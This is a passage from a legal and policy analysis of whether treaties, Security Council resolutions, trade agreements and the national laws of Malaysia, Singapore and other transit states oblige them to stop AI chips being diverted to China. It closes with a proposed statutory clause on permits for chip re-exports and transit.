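China and Russia have reasons to accept a rule this limited. Both voted for Resolutions 1373 and 1540. China's foreign ministry still praises Resolution 1540 for keeping weapons from non-State actors, and the rule would not deprive Chinese companies or the Chinese army of any chips. Russia proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016, and in March 2024 gunmen from an ISIL affiliate killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

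Council members would still bargain over the terms of a rule to keep model weights from terrorists. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone, including terrorists, can download. China would want the rule to exempt lawful publication or to apply only to models more dangerous than those it publishes. American companies also publish models and might ask for the same. If the exemption were broad, the rule would protect secret weights while similar ones were freely available. A technical threshold would avoid this for a time, but someone would have to update it. If that were left to a Council sanctions committee, any of the 15 members could block a change, because these committees decide by consensus.

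China and Russia would also resist foreign inspections of their laboratories and any authority to stop ships. They might insist on a clause protecting peaceful trade, like the one in the preamble to Resolution 1540. The word "terrorist" could also cause disputes, since governments apply it to very different groups. A draft that combined the UN's list of ISIL and Al-Qaida associates with a defined weapons purpose would avoid most of these disputes.

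The United States might be as hard to persuade as China. The position Kratsios set out in September 2026 leaves little room for new global rules on AI. But Washington drafts the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions, and in 2025 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of AI. American officials might accept a text about terrorists and pathogens that they would reject if it were presented as AI governance.

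Even this narrow duty would have some effect on ordinary diversion in Malaysia or Singapore. A data centre has to find out who its customers are before it can refuse dangerous ones, and the same checks might reveal that a customer is the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. For that reason, China would probably oppose any requirement to share the findings with other governments.

### Why the Council will not enforce American chip controls

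China would have reason to veto a resolution obliging transit states to apply the American chip rules, because those rules limit its own industry and army. Russia, another target of the controls, would have the same reason. Neither country would have to abstain from a vote on a binding decision under Chapter VII, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The General Assembly could take up the matter after a veto, but its resolution would be only a recommendation.

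The United States might also struggle to find the nine votes a resolution needs. Malaysia, Indonesia and other importers would lobby against a text that put their trade under another country's rules, and they could reuse the arguments from the 2004 dispute over Council legislation. They could also argue that the American control list changes too often to serve as international law. If the Council had copied the list into a resolution in mid-2025, the United States would have needed the Council's agreement before allowing H200 sales to China that December.

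## Export-control regimes, treaties and bilateral deals as a source of the duty

A state can also take on a duty by joining an arrangement or signing a treaty. Several instruments deal with sensitive goods in transit or with diversion. For AI chips, it matters whether each instrument legally binds its members, whether transit states have joined, whether it covers goods that only pass through, and whether it covers intangible transfers such as files sent over a network.

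### The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Arms Trade Treaty and EU law

Most coordination of controls on dual-use goods takes place in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. The members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use items, and each controls those items under its own law. The arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee whose members could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no such veto, and the founding document makes every decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". These commitments are political, so a member that licensed every shipment would displease the others but would not break international law.

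Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires consensus among its members, which include Russia. The United States set its 2022 thresholds for AI chips outside the arrangement, and Russia has strong reason to keep them off the list. The list does control powerful computers, but it measures them by how fast they do arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, while AI training mostly uses numbers with far fewer bits. A server full of H100s may exceed the Wassenaar threshold anyway, but a designer can raise a chip's AI performance while cutting its 64-bit performance, as Nvidia did with its B300.

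The larger problem is that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and neither is China. The arrangement has guidelines on transit and transshipment and on electronic transfers of software and technology, but they are voluntary even for members. A customs officer in Port Klang therefore has no task under Wassenaar. Its control list affects her work only because Malaysia, like Singapore, modelled much of its own list on those of the supplier groups, and her authority to act comes from Malaysian law.

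The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is binding and covers both transit and diversion. Article 9 requires parties to regulate the transit and transshipment of conventional arms "where necessary and feasible". Article 11 requires every party involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. Exporting, transit and importing states must cooperate and share information. A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, such as alerting other states and examining the shipment.

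If the two articles covered advanced chips instead of conventional arms, they would impose something close to the duty that the United States wants. But they apply only to eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms. A separate article covers parts, but only exports that provide the capability to assemble one of those weapons, and Article 9 does not extend to parts. The treaty therefore requires a port authority to be able to regulate a container of rifles but not a container of servers. It also has no provision on files or rented computing power. More than 110 states have joined, including China in 2020. As of 2025, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE had signed without ratifying. The United States has not ratified the treaty either, and in 2019 it announced that it did not intend to.

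The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation comes closest to a working transit rule for goods like these. Its definition of transit includes goods that change ships in a free zone and goods that stay on the aircraft that brought them. Article 7 lets the authorities of the member state where listed items are located prohibit their transit "at any time" if the items are or may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles that can deliver them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or use as parts for weapons exported without permission. A member state can extend this power to unlisted items.

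Suppose a crate of Nvidia servers flies from Taipei to Shanghai by way of Liège. If the servers are on the EU list and Belgian officials suspect that they are going to a missile laboratory, the officials can demand a permit or stop the crate. They have no such power under Article 7 if the buyer is a chatbot company. They may also lack it if the buyer is in the Chinese army, because the EU's arms embargo on China comes from a political declaration of 1989, and the regulation recognises only embargoes that rest on more formal decisions. Even where the power exists, Belgium can choose whether to use it, because the wording of Article 7 is "may".

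The regulation is better on intangible transfers because its definition of export includes sending listed software or technology abroad electronically and making it available online to people outside the EU. The regulation therefore covers someone in Belgium who sends such a file to Shanghai, but not a file that crosses a Belgian network on its way from somewhere else, because its definition of transit is based on customs procedures for goods.

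| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty | EU dual-use regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who has joined? | 42 states, Russia among them; none in Southeast Asia | More than 110 states; several transit hubs have only signed | The 27 EU members |
| Does it cover transit? | Voluntary guidelines | Yes, for weapons | Yes, as a power to stop listed items meant for certain uses |
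| Does it cover intangible transfers? | Listed software and technology, through national law | No | Yes for exports, no for transit |
| What must a port do about AI servers? | Nothing | Nothing | Hold them if the national authority decides to stop them |

None of the three obliges Malaysia or Singapore to stop a shipment of AI chips. The United States has instead sought agreements with individual governments.

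### What the US–Malaysia agreement requires

Donald Trump and Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It deals mostly with tariffs, but Article 5.2 covers export controls. Under the American Presidency Project's text, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia "shall" use its domestic regulatory process to cooperate with the United States in regulating sensitive technology through the existing multilateral regimes. It must also use that process to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means selling a customer what the American rules stop others from selling.

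This goes much further than the Arms Trade Treaty or the EU regulation, because the wording is mandatory and the duty is not limited to weapons uses. The article never mentions transit, but the American controls apply to re-exports and to foreign-made servers, so a country that aligned with them would have to control the same movements. Its port authorities would need legal power to hold a crate of H100s bound for Shanghai if the shipment had no American licence. The ban on undermining the controls could also extend to rented computing power, since a listed company that rents restricted chips in a data centre gets the same computing power as it would from smuggled ones.

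The phrase "in force" in Article 5.2 is ambiguous. If it covers whatever controls the United States has at any given time, then Malaysia agreed in 2025 to follow rules that did not yet exist, including the remote access rule of November 2026. The rest of the agreement supports a narrower reading, limited to controls that existed in 2025. Article 2.12 asks Malaysia to try to align its border measures with those that the United States "may adopt in the future", and Article 5.2 has no similar wording. But a list fixed in 2025 would soon become absurd, because Malaysia might have to keep blocking H200 sales to China after Washington had started to allow some of them. Either reading is reasonable, and the agreement does not provide for a tribunal to choose between them.

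The second paragraph of Article 5.2 is less demanding, requiring Malaysia to cooperate, consistently with its own law, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List and on two US Treasury sanctions lists. Megaspeed has been on the Entity List since November 2026, so a Malaysian data-centre company that deals with it would be an obvious subject for cooperation. But Malaysia could meet this duty by talking to American officials in good faith, even if it never passed a ban.

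Article 5.3 uses the word "transshipment" for goods sent through Malaysia to avoid American tariffs. It therefore applies to trade towards the United States, not China, and is not the clause on chips.

Both governments have described the export-control article in milder terms than its text. The American summary, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, refers only to "cooperating on export controls and investment security". The article was controversial enough in Malaysia that the trade ministry (MITI) included a question about whether it could undermine Malaysian sovereignty in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). According to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025), the ministry maintained that the agreement fully protected sovereignty and policy autonomy.

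Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told parliament that Malaysia had to discuss matters with Washington but act only "if necessary", according to Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. He was defending Article 5.1, under which Malaysia is to match certain American import restrictions. That article qualifies the duty in ways such as referring to a "shared" security concern and giving the option to agree a timeline. The paragraph of Article 5.2 that requires Malaysia to align with American export controls has neither qualification, so his defence does not apply to that duty.

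The agreement would not protect Malaysia from China's legal objections. Two states cannot remove a third state's rights by agreement between themselves, so China could still complain at the WTO if Malaysia copied a licensing rule aimed at one country. Article 7.1 recognises the parties' existing WTO rights and obligations, including the security exception, but gives Malaysia no new defence.

### Whether the agreement is in force

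Under Article 7.2, the agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Signing the agreement therefore did not bring it into force.

Before that could happen, the US Supreme Court removed the basis of the agreement. Malaysia had accepted it in return for a 19% tariff instead of a higher one, and exemptions for 1,711 products. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the court struck down the tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency powers law. On 15 March, Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of the agreement: "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (quoted in Malay Mail's *Johari*, 2026).

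That was a political statement with doubtful legal effect. An American ruling on the president's powers does not by itself cancel an international agreement, and a party leaves this one by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days. The position became less clear within days. Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) cites later Malaysian reports that Putrajaya had received no formal notice from Washington and was waiting for its next move.

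The government then began to treat the agreement as not yet final. In June, The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it as unratified. In July, Johari promised a proper assessment and consultation with MPs before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). But by 26 November, he was relying on the agreement to limit US tariffs. The US Trade Representative (USTR) had just proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and he replied that the total must not exceed the agreed 19%, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*.

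On this record, the agreement has been signed but not ratified and is not in force, so Article 5.2 does not currently bind Malaysia. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Johari's statement in March arguably ended even that duty, although his later statements suggest that Malaysia has not decided whether to join. Even if the duty remains, it would not require Malaysia to start applying American export controls before ratification. At most it might stop Malaysia from taking a drastic step, such as repealing its July 2025 permit requirement to attract the trade in restricted chips.

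Washington nevertheless judges Malaysia by the commitments. The proposed tariff on Malaysia could rise to 25% if USTR finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Malaysia likewise wants the tariff ceiling from an agreement that its own minister called void. Neither government can easily claim the benefits it gets from the agreement while denying the other's.

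Ratification would make Article 5.2 of the US–Malaysia agreement binding, but enforcement would remain crude. Under Article 7.4, a party that believes the other has breached the agreement can act under its own law after seeking consultations "when practicable". The United States would therefore decide for itself whether Malaysia had aligned closely enough with US export controls.

### Other trade agreements

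Besides its agreement with Malaysia, the United States had by April 2026 signed similar ones with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Taiwan, and had announced frameworks with the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and others, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report*. Jordan signed in July, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*.

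One of these agreements creates a duty to control chips only if it is in force and contains a chip-control clause that requires a result, not just cooperation. USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes the Cambodian deal as "a legally binding agreement", but that phrase does not specify how far Cambodia must follow American export controls or when any duty to do so begins.

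The transit states that matter most for chips are at different stages:

- **Taiwan** signed in February 2026. Because much of the hardware starts there, a Taiwanese duty to control exports could stop a server before it reached any transit state.
- **Thailand** signed only a joint statement on key terms, on 17 November 2026. Lawyers need about two months to finish the text, after which it goes to the cabinet, public consultation and parliament, according to CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms*. The commerce ministry has said that it will work to prevent circumvention of the new American chip rules, but that is a policy which a later government could drop.
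- **Vietnam** has been negotiating for more than a year and may conclude a deal in December 2026, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026). India has a framework from February but no final agreement.
- **Singapore** agreed with the United States in November 2026 to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access to advanced American technology, as CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports. This came after Washington had included Singapore in its new licence requirement. An agreement to keep talking creates no duty to inspect anything.

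When the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the White House said that the UAE had committed to aligning its national security rules with American ones and to strong protections against the diversion of American technology. This press summary shows that the UAE made a promise, but it does not specify which shipments the UAE must stop or whether either government intended the promise to be legally binding.

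### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a partnership meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Singapore signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. Malaysia was not among the founding signatories. The participants aim to keep sensitive technology from reaching what Washington calls countries of concern.

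A document can bind states without being called a treaty. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held that minutes signed by foreign ministers were an international agreement because they recorded commitments the two governments had accepted. The Pax Silica declaration does not meet that standard. It sets out common aims but has no list of controlled items, no rule on transit or file transfers, no ratification procedure and no consequence for a state that does little to pursue those aims. Singapore might embarrass itself in front of its partners by letting a crate of servers go on to Hong Kong, but the declaration would not make the shipment unlawful.

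The declaration could still matter as a first step. Unlike Wassenaar, it puts chip producers, such as Japan and South Korea, in the same group as trading hubs. Neither Russia nor China has a say in the group's next steps. A binding annex on transit would be easier to negotiate in this group than in a body that includes Russia and decides by consensus, but it would not cover Malaysia unless Malaysia chose to join.

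### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Researchers have proposed agreements specifically for AI chips. The most developed is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would likewise forbid its parties to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that does not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.

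A party would have to regulate frontier AI at home, meet the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report transfers to a registry.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible.
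3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, which might include location checks.
4. Parties withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency's system.

The second phase would bring the biggest change for a transit state. At present, a Malaysian reseller can claim that it sold its servers and knows nothing more. Under a chain of custody, it would have to name the next holder or be held responsible for the loss. But Belfield suggests that the registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would reliably record the first sale but miss later ones, when the chips in the Megaspeed and Greg Lui cases were allegedly diverted. To track diversion, the registry would have to include small resellers and data-centre companies from the beginning.

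Non-members would lose access to new chips. Belfield thinks this is a serious penalty because stockpiled chips become uncompetitive within a few years, once a better generation is available. Few governments would need to agree to impose it. The companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five countries could start the agreement by themselves.

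Malaysia would have good reasons to join. Its data centres depend on imported chips, and a published standard would let it know what it must do to keep receiving them. The American rules have not offered that certainty, as Malaysia found when its companies came under the licence requirement in November 2026. Belfield also expects members to refuse to supply any "compute haven", a country that attracts business with lax rules. A state could avoid that label by passing the agency's checks.

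Transit states also have reasons to stay out. Malaysia would have to build a regulator for frontier AI developers that are mostly foreign, and it could lose Chinese customers. Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, as an unfair division between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it. The nuclear treaty at least promised states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. Belfield's agency would have a similar mandate to share access and benefits, and a transit state's decision would probably depend on how much the agency actually shared.

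His 2024 assumption that diversion was relatively small, which he based on most assessments at the time, now looks outdated. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. If that estimate is roughly right, many chips would still be diverted under an agreement among five producers, and the agreement would need transit states' cooperation from the first phase.

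### Proposals that bring in China or use wider trade penalties

Other proposals begin with the need to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how governments such as those of the United States and China could verify each other's adherence to limits on AI. They would start by locating the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Future chips could report their own location, provided nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each one.

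In this scheme, export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. The parties would therefore have an interest in restricting exports together, and a country outside the system could expect to receive few chips or none. A transit state that wanted to keep its data centres would have to admit inspectors.

Even modest smuggling threatens such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, which would require inspectors to watch clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. Bloomberg found a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's imports and the equipment at its sites.

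Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further in November 2025 with a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, and members would have to put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s (two ordinary servers) in a monitored facility. Members would also have to stop transferring chips to non-members, or the halt would fail. Almost every commercial AI data centre in Johor would be monitored. Malaysia would accept that only if it shared the fear of superintelligence or if both the United States and China insisted.

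*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a broader use of trade restrictions. An international organisation would certify that a country regulates AI properly. Members could then refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods whose production involved AI in those countries. For a country that depends on electronics exports, as Malaysia largely does, the import ban might hurt more than losing the chips. However, the proposal would require a country to supervise the AI developers on its territory, so it would stop diversion only if the certification standard also included controls on re-export.

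Whether China belongs to an agreement changes what a transit state has to weigh. Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to begin among American allies, so by stopping a shipment under it, Malaysia would take the American side in a dispute with its own largest trading partner. Under an agreement that included China, Malaysian customs would be looking for chips bound for undeclared sites or for countries outside the agreement, and China would have its own reason to want them found. Malaysia could sign that kind of agreement without choosing between its suppliers and its customers. But that kind is the furthest from existing, because the United States and China would first have to agree on limits for themselves.

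## Writing the duty into a transit country's own law

The Security Council or a treaty can bind Malaysia, but a customs officer in Port Klang needs a Malaysian statute to hold a crate of servers. Its drafters must decide which chips and movements it covers, what a trader must know to commit an offence, how much weight to give a foreign licence, and what happens to the goods and their owner after a breach. Malaysia made these choices in July 2025, in a short directive that controls much less than the government suggested when announcing it.

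### Malaysia's directive on advanced AI chips

Malaysia controls exports under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which parliament passed because of Resolution 1540, according to MITI's *FAQ*. Goods on the strategic items list need a permit for every export, transshipment or transit, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The trade minister can add goods to the list by publishing an order in the official gazette.

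Section 12 of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that the government put to parliament, is a catch-all control for goods that are not on the list. An exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they have informed him that the item will or may serve a "restricted activity", or if he otherwise knows or has reason to believe this. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with people engaged in such work.

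On 14 July 2025 the Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the Act, applied section 12 to AI chips. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and servers that contain such chips. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and servers that contain them, if the chips' performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is high enough. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main category mirrors the American one. Nvidia's H100 is far above the 4,800 threshold, while its H20, with a TPP of about 2,368 and a low performance density, falls just outside the directive.

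A trader who knows of a restricted activity, or has reasonable grounds to suspect one, must notify the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat 30 days before shipping. The secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead, and the trader then applies for a permit. The application must include a re-export licence from the "originating countries" and the manufacturer's export-control classification.

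MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* describes a broader procedure. Anyone whose product meets the specifications, or who cannot tell whether it does, must email an assessment form 30 days before shipment. On the form, they must state who the end user is, whether it is a military body, where the goods will finally go and whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export. The secretariat then tells them whether the shipment needs a permit. The procedure also applies in Malaysia's free zones, where goods can enter and leave free of customs duty.

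The Act covers all the relevant movements of hardware, because its definition of export includes re-exports and its definition of transit includes goods that are not unloaded in Malaysia. The main exception is for foreign ships and aircraft that are only passing through in accordance with international law. The Act does not control imports. In the 2010 text, section 12 requires notice only of an intention to export, but the directive extends that duty to transshipment and transit, so a defence lawyer could argue that the Controller went further than the section allows.

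### Whether Malaysian law stops re-exports to China

MITI announced a stricter rule than the one it issued. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the press statement that accompanied the directive, said that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips required a permit. Newspapers repeated this, including The Star in *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) also reported that the rule applies only if the trader knows or suspects misuse, but not that the misuse must involve weapons of mass destruction.

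The condition changes the result for most shipments. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes from a plain reading that a trader who neither knows nor suspects such a use does not have to give notice. Baker McKenzie also questioned how far the directive would affect sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Shipping a server out of Malaysia without a permit in August 2025 therefore did not necessarily break Malaysian law.

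The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte, which assembled the Blackwell rack later found in Shanghai, shipped it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, after the directive took effect. If the customer sent the rack on openly, with accurate customs papers, to a commercial data centre, the customer would have needed a permit under the press statement, but under the directive only if it had reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The customer might have ignored the guideline by not sending in the form, but according to the guideline, the penalty is based on section 12, which contains the weapons condition.

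Section 12 applies once the authorities have informed a trader of the danger, whatever the trader believes. A prosecutor could argue that the Controller had informed every trader through the directive, which opens by describing the chips as ones "that may be used in a restricted activity". But the Act defines every unlisted item as one that may have such a use, so this reading would make the directive's own condition pointless.

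The ministry could also have used stricter wording. Four weeks later, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025) informed traders that isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals, may be used in a restricted activity, and told anyone shipping them to apply for a permit. The chip directive instead follows the wording of a December 2024 directive on ball bearings. The ministry rescinded the isocyanate controls in May 2026.

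Some servers may need a permit under a different rule, which covers any item on the strategic items list, whatever its use. Baker McKenzie therefore advises exporters to check whether their chips are already listed. If Malaysia's entry for computers follows the Wassenaar one, a server with eight H100s is probably on the list, but a rack of B300s may not be. The directive treats some computers as "unlisted" even though it identifies them by their entry on the list.

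Listing the chips themselves would settle the matter. In the July 2025 press statement, Malaysia promised to review whether to list them and described the directive as a way to close gaps in the meantime. A year later, it still called the chips unlisted in the notification recorded in the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). None of the ministry's notices up to 9 October 2026, on the page headed by MITI's *Invitation to STA 2010 Client's Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)* (2026), announces a listing.

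The ministers' remarks of November 2026 fit this reading better than the headlines suggest. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of Speedmatrix, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he was describing a company that buys chips for use in its own data centres, which the Act does not cover. The next day his ministry announced checks on whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done it "in accordance with the law", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A deputy minister then told parliament of a review to find illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The last two statements imply that Malaysian law forbids some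 re-exports.

Johari came closer to admitting a gap when he said the government was examining whether existing laws could deal with transactions that violate American restrictions, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. The stronger claim that Malaysia "lacks specific laws" against re-export appears in The Rakyat Post's introduction, without a quotation from any minister. That claim is overstated, since the directive covers weapons uses and customs law covers false declarations, but it is close to right when the goods are declared honestly and the buyer is commercial.

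The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, added on 25 November that Malaysia had not approved the shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. His statement leaves open whether they needed approval.

### Singapore's use of fraud law

Singapore has had a strategic goods law since 2003. Like Malaysia's, it requires permits for listed goods and has a catch-all for unlisted goods linked to weapons of mass destruction, so it leaves a similar gap for commercial AI. In April 2025 the authorities issued an advisory warning companies not to use Singapore to evade other countries' controls on chips. WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) calls the advisory unprecedented. An advisory creates no offence, however, and the government maintains that it does not enforce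 unilateral foreign controls. Its prosecutors have used the general criminal law instead.

According to Outlook India, police allege that buyers falsely told server suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, that Singapore-based firms would be the end users. If so, the buyers obtained the servers by deception. Prosecutors can prove that offence without showing that any chips reached China or that anyone broke American law.

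Prosecutors charged three men in early 2025. In July 2026 they charged Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life over alleged false claims. In November they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, Tom's Hardware reports. Prosecutors say the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reason to believe that the servers were linked to Aperia's criminal conduct. NJ Global Financial faces 35 charges and Superphi faces six.

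This extends fraud law to people who made no statements to the supplier. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, the servers were proceeds of crime, and a later buyer who had reason to believe that can also be guilty. The authorities have frozen a property worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The case now involves five individuals and six companies. As of mid-November 2026, the reports mention no convictions, and Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

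Fraud law also allows longer prison terms. Shi faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge. A first offence under the strategic goods law carries at most two years, according to Singapore Customs' *What are the penalties for offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act?* A false statement to a supplier is an offence whoever the eventual customer is, so Singapore can prosecute these cases without taking a position on American policy towards China.

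But the offence depends on a lie. If a buyer tells the supplier that the servers are going to Shanghai and the supplier sells anyway, nobody has been defrauded. A buyer who honestly meant to use the servers in Singapore and resells them a year later is also hard to convict, because the statement was true when the buyer made it. If someone deceives a supplier in Taipei and the servers only change planes at Changi, most of the crime takes place outside Singapore. A data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese developer may have described itself accurately as the end user.

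Fraud law also works mostly after the event. A permit system lets an officer ask for a document before the plane leaves. A fraud investigator needs evidence of what the buyer said and knew, and foreign suppliers and governments hold some of that evidence. Singapore's authorities complained in November 2026 that they had received only limited information or assistance from the United States in their 2025 inquiry, according to The Straits Times.

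### Thailand, Indonesia, the UAE and Taiwan

Thailand's 2019 trade control law covers export, re-export, transit and transshipment, but its catch-all provision, like those of Malaysia and Singapore, concerns weapons of mass destruction. In 2021 the UAE replaced its export law with a decree on goods subject to non-proliferation, which also covers re-export and transit. As of 2025, Indonesia had no comprehensive strategic trade law and relied on customs rules and separate statutes for particular materials, such as nuclear material, so it would have to start with a basic permit system.

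Taiwan's system is the most useful for controlling chips. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, and the government keeps a list of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without permission. In June 2025 it added Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Exporters in Taiwan must therefore seek permission to send controlled goods to Huawei even if nobody suspects the goods will be used in weapons.

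### A clause that would cover ordinary diversion

To reach a commercial buyer, a transit country could adopt a clause along these lines:

1. Nobody may export, transship or bring in transit a chip above the scheduled thresholds, or a computer containing one, without a permit. A re-export counts as an export, and free zones are not exempt.
2. The authority may refuse a permit if it suspects a military or weapons use, if it cannot verify the end user, or if the shipment would break a promise about end use that someone made to obtain the goods.
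3. A person who ships without a permit commits an offence, but has a defence if they made all reasonable inquiries and believed that the goods needed none.
4. An officer may detain the goods until the authority decides, and a court may forfeit them and impose a fine of up to three times their value.

#### A list or a catch-all

An officer can apply a list by checking whether a chip exceeds 4,800 TPP, without having to establish what the trader knew or intended. India's control list sets performance thresholds for chips and computers, according to Outlook India. But a list requires lawful exporters to get permits too, which is a burden in a country that assembles servers for the whole world. Designers can also build chips to fall just below a threshold, and the thresholds need updating over time.

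A catch-all puts little burden on ordinary trade and covers chips that nobody thought to list, but it applies only to the end uses the law names. Malaysia's is too narrow for this problem. Japan widened its own in October 2025, so an exporter of ordinary goods such as integrated circuits now needs a licence if it finds a significant risk that someone will use them to develop conventional weapons (Baker McKenzie, 2025). That would cover sales to a missile designer but not to a chatbot company.

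The two tools work best together, with a list for powerful chips and a military catch-all for everything else. Malaysia could adopt the list without a new Act, because the minister can add the directive's annex to the strategic items list by gazette order. Every export of a listed item would then need a permit. Resolution 1540's duty of effective control would also apply to listed items, which may make a cautious government hesitate.

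Malaysia has another unused option. Its 2010 law lets the minister name prohibited end users, to whom nobody may send listed goods, or unlisted goods that could have a weapons use. Naming a few brokers in Shenzhen would resemble Taiwan's approach and require no change to the list of goods. But brokers can form new companies faster than the minister can publish orders, and Beijing would object to each designation.

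#### Transit and free zones

If the law left out transit, smugglers could avoid it by booking a through shipment and never importing the chips. However, applying the same terms to transit as to export is impractical. Shippers do not give 30 days' notice of cargo that spends four hours in Kuala Lumpur, and the airline may know only what is on the manifest. A drafter could keep the permit requirement for transit but let a valid export licence from the country of departure satisfy it, and reserve inspections for suspicious-looking cargo. This would also fit the freedom of transit under the GATT better than a long notice period.

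The same rule should apply in free zones as in the rest of the territory. MITI's guideline lists goods sent to a free zone with an unclear onward destination as a warning sign, so exempting the zones would remove the control where the risk of diversion is high.

#### What the trader must know

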